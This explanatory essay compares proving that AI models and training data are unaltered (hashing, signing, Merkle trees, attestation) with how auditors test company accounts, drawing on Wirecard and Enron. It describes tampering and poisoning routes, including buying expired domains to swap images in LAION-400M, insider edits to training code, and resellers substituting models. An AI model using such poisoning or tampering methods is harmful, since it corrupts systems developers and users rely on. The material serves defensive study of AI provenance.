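# Proving that an AI model and its training data have not been altered, compared with auditing financial statements

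## What has to be shown, and the tools for showing it

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a file of numbers that a computer derives from a large body of text or other data. Anyone with access to the file or the data can change it, usually without leaving a mark that a person would notice. Buyers, regulators and independent auditors therefore need a way to check that a model and its training data are what the developer says they are. The methods come mostly from cryptography and computer security, but the problem is older. Like an AI developer, a company that publishes accounts writes its own record and has reasons to make it look better than it should. Auditors of accounts have long tested such records from outside and reported on them with reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence.

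*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes two ways a developer could mislead an auditor. The developer could present a false or partial training set, which the auditor would have no technical means of detecting. Or it could let the auditor honestly examine one model and certify, say, that it contains no copyright-protected material, then put a different model into production. Millet's company sells secure-hardware products, so the authors have an interest in recommending secure hardware, but both problems exist whether or not it is the right remedy. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to tempt even developers without malicious intent to under-report how much training, and how many unplanned changes, went into a working product.

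### How training turns data into a model

A model begins as a set of random numbers called weights, or parameters. In each step of training a language model, the computer takes a batch of documents and has the model predict each next word from the words before it. The computer then measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it, and moves each weight a little in the better direction. For example, if a weight is 0.400, the slope of the error is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.400 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.395. The next step starts from the new values with a new batch. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and the last copy is the finished model.

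The running example is a fictional developer that has 2^30 documents, about 1.07 billion, and trains a model for 100,000 steps. If training uses each document once, each step uses roughly 10,700 of them. The developer divides the run into 100 segments of 1,000 steps and saves a checkpoint after each segment, so the model trains on about 10.7 million documents between checkpoints. The finished model has 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 26 gigabytes, which the developer stores in several files. The 100 checkpoints together take up 2.6 terabytes.

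Each document shifts billions of weights by tiny amounts, and nobody can simply read from the final 26 gigabytes which documents the model was trained on. Training the model again does not settle the question either, even for someone who can afford it, because hardware-level noise keeps any two training runs from ending in exactly the same weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023).

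### Five claims

"This model has not been altered" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support another, so it helps to name each one.

1. The release claim: this file is the one the developer released.
2. The data claim: this is the data the developer recorded.
3. The training claim: this data produced this model.
4. The service claim: this model is the one that answers users.
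5. The completeness claim: the record leaves nothing out.

The release claim and the data claim are comparatively easy to show, since each compares a thing with an earlier record of it, but both depend on that record being accurate. Models on public hubs (sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models) usually come with a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model and its uses. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing prevents a publisher from lying on the card, and that cards are often vague about the training data in particular.

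The training claim is harder because it links a body of data to a file of weights. In Choi and colleagues' setup, a prover makes the claim and a verifier checks it. The prover has trained weights W* on data D* but may report some other data D. With high probability, a sound test accepts an honest report and rejects any false report (D ≠ D*) that the prover could feasibly compute. The report is a training transcript, which in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) consists of the training settings, the sequence of data and a series of checkpoints. A transcript on its own is easy to forge. For instance, the prover can claim that the starting weights were already W*, so that the reported training did not need to change them. Choi and colleagues offer several tests that catch known forgeries, but they concede that none is provably robust.

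The service claim is hard to check in practice because many users never hold the model file. They send text to a server and get text back. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints, each sold under the name of a particular model, and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed this check. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service, while the endpoints sold under its name scored about 37%. They also traced 17 such reselling services to 187 academic papers, whose results may describe a different model from the one named.

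Zhang and colleagues stress that tests of this kind are probabilistic, so a match with a different model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing tests either accuse honest providers who have made permitted changes to their set-up, or miss models derived from the claimed one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a report of what it ran, to show that the model being served is the one that was audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

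The completeness claim is the hardest to support because the evidence against it is, by definition, missing from the record. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it has scraped privately and then on the trust's data. If the developer reports only the later stage, its record is incomplete even though every entry is true. Auditors face the same problem with unrecorded debts, because they can trace every entry in the books to an invoice and still miss an invoice that nobody entered.

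A full proof of the training claim, covering every step from starting weights known to be random to the finished model, would rule out undisclosed training data. It would not show whether the rest of the record is complete, since the developer could still have discarded test results or trained other models that it did not mention.

### Hash, signature, commitment and Merkle tree

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. So the fictional developer can hash its model files today and again next year, and if the hashes match, the files are identical. A different hash shows only that something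 changed, which could be a single bit or the whole model.

Hashing makes a file tamper-evident, which means that people can detect a change afterwards but hashing does not prevent it. Meiklejohn and colleagues think detection is the right aim because many attacks on model hubs rely on stolen credentials or on tricking people, and security engineers have never found a reliable technical fix for either.

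A hash alone helps only if the user gets it from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, because someone who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash beside it. To address this with a digital signature, the developer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the signing software Sigstore hashes the content and then signs the short hash rather than the longer file. A user who downloads the model hashes it again and uses the public key to check the signature against the new hash. If a single weight has changed, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can make a new signature that passes.

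For a model in several files, the developer can sign a list of the files' hashes, so that replacing any file breaks the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes such a signature format. The chip maker NVIDIA already uses it to sign the models in its catalogue, but enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

A signature covers only the bytes that were signed, and people often run different ones. Many users of open models download a quantized version, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. An outsider could not recompute the file exactly from the recorded inputs for any of the 198, because none recorded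 the software environment used for the conversion. The problem is mostly poor record-keeping. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard PC processors. Signing the quantized file would not by itself show that it was converted faithfully, since a dishonest converter can validly sign a file he has altered.

A commitment fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later, or prove things about it without revealing it. Suppose the fictional developer wants to be able to show next year that it chose the order of its documents before training began. It publishes a hash of the order, and afterwards it cannot produce a different order with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If the only possible values are "yes" and "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.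 The developer therefore hashes the value together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the commitment. The date of the commitment also matters, because one made after training may fix an order that the developer chose to suit the result. A transparency log, which is a public append-only list, can show when a commitment appeared.

A single hash of a billion documents would be awkward to use, because a verifier who wanted to check one document would need all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four documents A, B, C and D, and with H for the hash function, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair-hashes together:

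root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

The developer publishes only the root. To show that C belongs to the collection, it hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the joint hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the root. Any other document in C's place would give a different root. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof. Four documents require two hashes, and the 2^30 documents of the example require 30, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

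Meiklejohn and colleagues propose structures of this kind for training data, so that a developer could later prove whether a given document was in the set it committed to. Proving that a novel is absent from that set would not prove that the developer never trained on the novel.

### Who might alter something

How much these tools help depends on who does the altering. An outsider, such as a hacker or the operator of the site that distributes the model, can swap released files, corrupt stored data or send users to a different model, so the release, data and service claims are all at risk. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to its own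 models, which it had been evaluating at the time. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, which is weaker than proof that no file changed.

Signatures work well against an outsider. A user with a signed model can check the file without relying on anyone's investigation, as long as the secret key was not among the stolen credentials. However, few users have had the chance to do this. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's signing feature.

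An insider can also put the training claim at risk by reaching the data or the training run before anyone signs anything. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was suing a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company alleges that the intern tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he or she was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated. If that is right, a signature on the resulting weights would have passed every check. Insiders can also change a model's behavior without altering its weights. Newsday (2025) reported that in May 2025 an xAI employee made an unauthorized change that directed the company's chatbot, Grok, to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics. A signature on the weights does not cover the instructions a company gives the model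 with each question. An insider who controls the signing key can also sign anything the developer can.

The developer can falsify all five claims. Signatures offer the least protection against this, because the developer holds the secret key and writes the record that it signs. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The Decoder (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to please human voters. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", and LMArena referred to a differing interpretation of its policy, so this may not have been deliberate deception. But Meta could have put a valid signature on both versions, and readers of the rankings could not have learned from either signature that the tested model was not the standard release.

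A developer's signature still prevents the developer from later denying that it signed the file. Proving more than that is difficult. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and an auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

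### Unaltered, accurate, lawful, safe

Proving all five claims would establish only the history of the model and its data. A collection full of factual errors can be hashed like any other, and so can one that the developer had no right to copy. Nor would the proof show that the model is safe. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that if the original weights are malicious and the converter rounds them honestly, exact recomputation reproduces the file and detects nothing.

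Aguirre and Millet are less consistent on this point. Their prototype uses a security chip to bind a training run's inputs to the resulting weights, and they write that this lets a verifier attest that the training introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). But they concede in their list of limitations that the project does not yet address detecting poisoned models and datasets. The concession is more reliable than the claim, since the prototype would record a poisoned document just as faithfully as a clean one.

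## How auditors test a company's accounts

Financial statements are a company's summary of what it owns, what it owes, and what it earned and spent over a period. Managers write them, and the investors and lenders who rely on them cannot see the underlying records. An outside accounting firm therefore examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the statements are right in all material respects. The company pays the firm, which gives the auditor a reason not to challenge the managers too strongly.

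In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditing listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Most other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The two sets of standards differ in detail, but an audit follows much the same steps under both.

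### Management signs first

Suppose a furniture maker reports a pre-tax profit of $40 million and says customers owe it another $60 million. Its own accountants produced both figures. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing it is false can go to prison for up to 20 years. Certification makes it harder for executives to deny responsibility for the accounts later, but it is not evidence that the figures are right.

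The Act also requires management to assess the company's internal controls every year. These are the procedures for preventing or catching errors and fraud, such as a rule that the clerk who approves a new supplier cannot also pay it. At larger listed companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on the controls.

When management issues financial statements, it makes specific claims, called assertions, which the auditor can test one at a time. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, sorts them into five categories. The ISAs list accuracy and cut-off separately, as the table does.

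| Assertion | What management claims | A possible test at the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The stock is real and the recorded sales took place | Choose sofas from the stock list and find them in the warehouse |
| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing | Choose sofas in the warehouse and find them on the list |
| Accuracy and valuation | The amounts are right | Recalculate invoices and look for stock that will sell only at a loss |
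| Cut-off | Each transaction is in the right year | Compare the shipping dates of late-December sales with the dates in the books |
| Rights and obligations | The company owns its assets, and the debts are its own | Read contracts for goods that it holds on behalf of someone else |
| Presentation and disclosure | The statements classify and describe each item properly | Check that a loan due within a year appears as short-term debt |

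Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks items from the inventory list and looks for them in the warehouse. This can reveal a listed sofa that does not exist, but not a sofa missing from the list, so to test completeness the auditor picks items in the warehouse and checks that they are listed.

### Deciding where to look

Auditors cannot check every transaction of a large company, so they start by judging where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. At the furniture maker, the auditor might worry about December sales if managers' bonuses depend on the annual total. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, describes three conditions generally present when fraud occurs: a motive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for the people involved to justify it to themselves. Auditors must presume that there is a risk of fraud in revenue.

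The auditor also decides how large an error must be to matter. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to change the decision of someone relying on the report. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives $2 million here, though the standards do not fix a percentage. A smaller amount can still be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Since several smaller errors can add up, the auditor uses a lower limit for each account, perhaps $1.2 million for the unpaid customer invoices.

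### Testing the controls

If the furniture maker's controls work, the auditor can test fewer individual transactions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers the audit of internal control, describes a walkthrough as often the best way to understand the controls. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one sale from the customer's order to the final entry in the books, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them along the way.

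The auditor then tests whether the important controls work in practice. Asking the staff gives the weakest evidence and is never enough by itself. Watching them perform the control is better, inspecting the documents is better still, and independently repeating the control usually gives the strongest evidence. For example, if the company's software should refuse any invoice without a matching shipping record, the auditor can try to enter such an invoice and check whether the software refuses it. Auditors also vary their tests from year to year so the company cannot predict them.

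A material weakness is a gap in a company's controls serious enough that there is a reasonable possibility a material error would get through. It can exist even when this year's accounts are correct. An auditor who finds one must report that the company's internal control is not effective.

Controls are least reliable against the people who run them. A finance director can get around a control that works on everyone else by ordering staff to record a false sale. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to check for this kind of management override in every audit. They look for suspicious journal entries (direct adjustments to the books) and review earlier estimates to see whether management's errors were all in the same direction.

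### Gathering the evidence

Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else. The PCAOB adds that collecting more of the same weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. For example, a reply from the bank is better evidence of a company's balance than many internal memos about it.

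In a procedure called confirmation, auditors write to a bank or a customer, ask what balance its records show, and compare the answer with the company's books. The PCAOB recently replaced its confirmation standard, which was more than 30 years old according to its *What Was Changed*. The new standard, *AS 2310*, applies to fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. For cash held by third parties and money owed by customers, the auditor must confirm the balance or look directly at the outside party's records. For money owed by customers, the auditor may instead use indirect evidence if experience suggests that customers will not answer.

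Much of the new standard concerns who handles the messages. The auditor must choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies, because the company could alter any messages it handled. A reply from an unexpected address is a warning sign. If an electronic service carries the messages, the auditor must check its protection against interception, and must not use the service if the company could override that protection. Some requests leave the balance blank for the bank to fill in. This gives better evidence than asking the bank to confirm a printed figure, but fewer recipients reply.

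Other evidence comes through the company. The furniture maker might hand over a supplier's invoice as a PDF, and the auditor would have to consider whether somebody had edited it. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, an amendment to *AS 1105* requires auditors to find out where such files came from and how the company handled them (PCAOB, 2025). They must also test the files for changes or test the controls that should prevent changes. The amendment does not require hashes or digital signatures. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests a forgery.

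For large populations of similar items, the auditor can take a sample. Suppose the auditor wants to be about 95% confident that less than $1.2 million of the $60 million in unpaid invoices is false. That limit is 2% of the total. One common method treats the balance as 60 million separate dollars, picks 150 of them at random and examines the invoice to which each dollar belongs, so that larger invoices have a greater chance of selection. If 2% of the dollars were false, the chance of missing every one of them would be

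0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. If all 150 dollars turn out to belong to genuine invoices, the auditor has the confidence wanted. An auditor who instead picks invoices because they look suspicious may well find more errors, but cannot project the result onto the rest.

The calculation assumes that the auditor will recognize a false invoice when they see it. It also covers only what is in the books. To find bills that nobody entered, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for instance at payments the company made after the year ended. The possible error from missing bills is also harder to bound because, as the PCAOB notes, a company can generally overstate a balance by no more than the recorded amount but can understate it by more.

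### Four possible opinions

At the end of the audit, the auditor adds up the errors found, asks management to correct them and chooses an opinion. An unqualified, or clean, opinion states that the accounts are presented fairly in all material respects. If a material problem affects only one part of the accounts, such as the value of inventory, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair except for that problem. If the problem affects the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, which means that readers should not rely on them. An auditor who could not get enough evidence, and thinks the possible effects are widespread, issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion.

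Auditors of companies listed in the US rarely issue anything but a clean opinion on the financial statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets there, generally does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so companies have a strong reason to correct the figures first. The auditor's influence therefore comes largely from being able to refuse a clean opinion, and outsiders don't see how often that leads a company to correct its figures.

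Even a clean opinion gives only reasonable assurance, and according to the PCAOB's fraud standard, a properly performed audit may miss a material fraud.

### Why false accounts are hard to keep up

Accounts have two features that help an auditor. The first is double entry, under which a bookkeeper records every transaction in at least two places. When the furniture maker sells a $1,000 sofa on credit, revenue goes up by $1,000 and so does the amount that customers owe. When the customer pays, cash goes up by $1,000 and the amount owed goes down. The books must balance throughout:

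assets = liabilities + owners' equity

A manager who invents a $1,000 sale must also invent a customer who owes $1,000. If that customer never pays, the debt becomes overdue and the auditor asks about it. The manager can record a false payment, but then the books show $1,000 of cash that is not in the bank.

Auditors can also check a company's accounts against records that other parties keep of the same transactions. Banks know what the company has deposited, customers know what they have bought, and suppliers know what they are owed. A fraud can be convincing only if these parties help or stay silent, or if the auditor doesn't ask them. Much of the data used to train an AI model has no counterparty that keeps such records.

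Double entry does not expose a transaction if the company leaves out both sides of it. If the furniture maker borrows through a separate firm and records neither the money nor the debt, its books still balance. Enron left existing debts off its books before it failed, whereas Wirecard, which also failed, had recorded an asset that apparently did not exist.

### Wirecard and the missing cash

For years EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave clean opinions on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. The money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines, but both said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents showing the balances were false. Wirecard then admitted that the cash probably did not exist and filed for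 insolvency within days.

The false assertion in Wirecard's accounts was existence, which confirmation is meant to test. The Financial Times reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask a bank in Singapore directly about large sums that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who was supposed to be looking after the money. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

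EY said this was an elaborate fraud, involving several parties in different countries, that even very thorough procedures might not uncover. The defence has some merit, since the PCAOB also warns that a third party colluding with management may send an auditor a false confirmation. But if the newspaper's account is right, the defence is weak for the earlier years, because a trustee's statement about a bank balance is no substitute for confirmation from the bank, which an auditor who doubted the trustee would usually seek.

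### Enron and the missing debts

Enron, an American energy company, kept a large part of its debt in separate partnerships. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such a partnership out of its own accounts if independent investors controlled it and had put in at least 3% of its capital. In November 2001 Enron admitted that some of its partnerships had not met these conditions. Its corrected accounts showed $628 million more debt at the end of 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the admission.

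Completeness was the main assertion that failed. One partnership, Chewco, fell short of the 3% because money from another Enron vehicle secured part of the supposedly independent capital. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, told Congress that Enron had not revealed its agreement with the bank about this money. A hidden side agreement is difficult for any auditor to find because it changes the meaning of documents that look genuine.

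Andersen was partly a victim, but it also had a conflict of interest. Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. An investigation by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on transactions with Chewco and a related group of partnerships. Andersen therefore had to audit some arrangements it had helped with, and if it objected, it risked losing its other fees as well as its audit fee.

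Andersen staff also destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on the intent the law required, but by then the firm had collapsed. Congress responded to the Enron scandal with Sarbanes-Oxley, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for altering, destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation.

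### How well audits work

PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of audits every year at firms with more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years at smaller firms. Their most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. Inspectors found this in 6 of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The accounts in those cases may still have been correct. Inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so the rate among all audits may well be lower.

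The combined rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The rate across all inspected firms reached 46% in 2023. In the 2025 inspections, the Big Four rate fell to 8%, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

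The fall to 8% may not reflect better audits. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), puts the odds of such an improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. The other main explanations are better audits and more lenient inspections. Before the results came out, the SEC had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post notes that the four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings. It says this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

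Regulators elsewhere reported no comparable drop. CPAB (2026), the Canadian regulator, found significant problems in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025, against 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. An international survey of audit regulators showed a slight increase in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The comparison is rough because these regulators inspect different audits by different methods, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 8% figure. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and its inspection results would be open to the same doubt if its overseers changed.

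Deficiency rates measure whether auditors followed the standards. Auditors can also be judged by the share of frauds they discover, and by that measure they do poorly. In 2024 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, published a study of 1,921 frauds committed against organizations by their own employees and managers. External auditors detected 3% of them, while tips exposed 43%. But most of these cases involved theft, often of amounts too small to be material to the accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), and credited auditors with bringing about 10% to light and employees with 17%.

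Both figures understate what audits achieve, because neither study could count the frauds that audits deterred or the false figures that auditors made managers correct before publication. Still, an annual audit alone does not protect a company well against fraud.

### What the public expects

An auditor who gives a clean opinion promises reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This does not cover small thefts, and a company with a terrible business can receive a clean opinion if its accounts describe the business accurately. The company's management and board remain primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. Many people take a clean opinion to mean that there is no fraud and that the company is sound. Accountants call the difference between this belief and what auditors promise the expectation gap.

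The public's misunderstanding explains only part of the gap. Auditors have a duty to look for material fraud, but the profession has sometimes talked as if they did not. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that this attitude could make auditors less sceptical and so less likely to detect fraud. It is reasonable for the public to expect better when an auditor accepts a trustee's screenshots in place of a bank's reply.

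Standard-setters have recently asked auditors to do more about fraud. The international board issued a revised fraud standard, ISA 240, in July 2025, which applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to RSM's *AICPA issues exposure draft and IAASB issues new standard on fraud* (2025). Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026) describes stronger requirements for assessing and responding to fraud risks, scepticism, and openness in reporting. Accounting Today's *AICPA approves auditing standard for spotting fraud* reports that a new American standard for audits outside the PCAOB's remit takes effect in December 2028. The PCAOB is still considering whether to revise its own fraud standard.

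## Fingerprinting the training data and signing the model

Auditors can ask a bank to confirm a company's cash balance, but much of an AI developer's training data has no outside party that could confirm it, so the developer has to make its own record. An early record is better evidence than a late one because it captures the data before anyone has a reason to change it. The finished model is a simpler case because it consists of a few files that should stay the same after release, and the industry now has a standard format for signing them.

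### When to hash the data

The fictional developer starts with three billion web pages. Its software strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and discards pages that a filter rates as poor, leaving the example's 2^30 documents. The developer then converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and fixes the order in which the model will read them.

The developer should hash the data at collection, after filtering and again just before training. A hash taken only at collection can later show that the raw pages are unchanged, but the model is trained on the filtered documents. A hash taken only just before training covers those documents, but it also includes anything an insider has already added to them. If an insider adds documents while the filtered collection is in storage, the hash taken before training will differ from the one taken after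 filtering.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others, gives similar advice for models in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The paper recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also says that signing the model again at publication is worthwhile, and that the same approach can work for datasets.

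### A billion documents under one root

A manifest lists each item in a collection with its hash. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for 2^30 documents take up 34 gigabytes, more than the 26-gigabyte model. The developer can keep the manifest private and publish only the 32-byte root of a Merkle tree built from it.

The tree has 30 rounds of pairing, compared with two in the four-document example. Storing every level takes about 69 gigabytes and lets the developer answer a question about any document without hashing the whole collection again.

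Suppose an auditor asks whether a particular news article belongs to the collection. The developer hands over the article, its position and 30 hashes. The first is the hash of the document next to it. The others cover the neighbouring group of two documents, the neighbouring group of four, and so on up to the other half of the collection. Together these groups contain every document except the article:

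1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^29 = 2^30 − 1

The auditor combines the hashes in the proof with the article's hash as before, using the position to decide which goes on the left, and compares the result with the published root. The auditor needs only the 960-byte proof instead of the 34-gigabyte list.

As with the furniture maker's inventory, an auditor who picks entries from the manifest and asks to see the documents tests only existence. To test completeness, the auditor must pick documents from the developer's storage or training machines and ask for a proof that each is in the tree. A document without a proof is missing from the record. The auditor cannot test storage that the developer has not disclosed.

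### Linking each step to its input

The developer also needs to connect the three records. For the filtering step, it can sign a statement that contains the root of the input documents, a hash of the filter program and its settings, the root of the output documents, and the date. The statement for the next step uses that output root as its input root. If someone swaps documents between the two steps, the roots no longer match.

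Matching roots do not show that the filter produced the output. A dishonest developer could run the filter, add documents of its own and sign the root of the enlarged collection. An auditor can look for this by choosing output documents at random, asking for the input each came from and running the filter on it again. The auditor should also run the filter on some discarded inputs to see whether it rejects them. These checks work for a filter that judges each document separately, but not for removing duplicates, where the result for one document depends on all the others.

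How many documents should the auditor choose? Liu and Tsai discuss the same question for spot checks on parts of a compressed model. If m of N items are false and the auditor checks k at random, then

1 − e^(−km/N) ≤ chance of catching at least one ≤ km/N

If 0.1% of the fictional developer's documents are false, 3,000 checks give about a 95% chance of finding one. But if the developer has planted only 1,000 documents, the same 3,000 checks give less than a 0.3% chance, and the auditor would need about 3.2 million checks to reach 95%. Financial auditors can accept this weakness because a few false invoices are usually immaterial. It is harder to assume that a few false documents are immaterial in training data, because someone may have written them to produce a particular behaviour.

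In October 2023 Google proposed treating model training like a software build, the process that turns source code into a finished program, with the training data as one of the recorded inputs. If an input later proved flawed, developers could look up which models to retrain. Google acknowledged that the existing standard for such records needed more work before it could describe datasets properly. Dataset signing still lags behind model signing. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, in which the Sigstore project announced version 1.0 of its model-signing software, mentions datasets only as a future extension.

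### Data that changes or disappears

Some large datasets only link to their data. The image collection LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A signature on the list can show whether the list has been altered, but not whether the images have. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how an attacker could buy domain names that had expired since the list was made and put different images at the old addresses. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 in 2022.

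The publisher of a list of image addresses can add a hash for each image, so that users can discard any download that does not match. Users will then also discard images that a website has only resized or saved in another format, and the usable part of the dataset will shrink over time. Two honest developers who download images from the same list a year apart will get different data. A developer that trains on images from such a list should therefore keep a copy of the images it received and hash that copy.

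European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. The developer can delete the text, but it cannot remove the document from a root it has already published. It can replace the document's hash with a "deleted" marker, recompute the 30 hashes from there to the root, and publish the new root in a signed statement that refers to the old one. The statement should give the document's position and the date of and reason for the deletion, because a developer might also delete a document to hide it from an auditor.

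Someone may also be able to recover a short document, such as a name and a phone number, by hashing guesses and comparing them with the old hash. The developer can prevent this by hashing each document with its own random number, as in a commitment, and destroying that number along with the text, but then auditors can't check the document against the hash either. A model trained before the deletion still depends on the old data, so its training record must keep pointing to the old root. Auditors of US listed companies do not face this conflict between deletion and verification with their own papers, which they must keep for seven years.

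In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* jointly with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends hashes for the items in web-scale datasets. It also recommends that organizations sign their original data, that whoever revises the data sign the new version, and that the history be kept in a signed, append-only record. None of this is legally required. The guidance is for organizations that want to protect their own data, so it offers little protection against a developer that falsifies its record.

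### Signing the finished model

A model release usually contains many files. If the developer signed each one separately, an attacker could combine an old file with newer ones and every signature would still be valid. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts the whole release under one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts the project, announced the format in June 2025.

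Suppose the fictional developer's release has six weight files of a little over 4 gigabytes each, a tokenizer that converts text into tokens, and a chat template, a short file that adds instructions and markers around each user's message. The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the disk and compares those hashes with the ones in the manifest.

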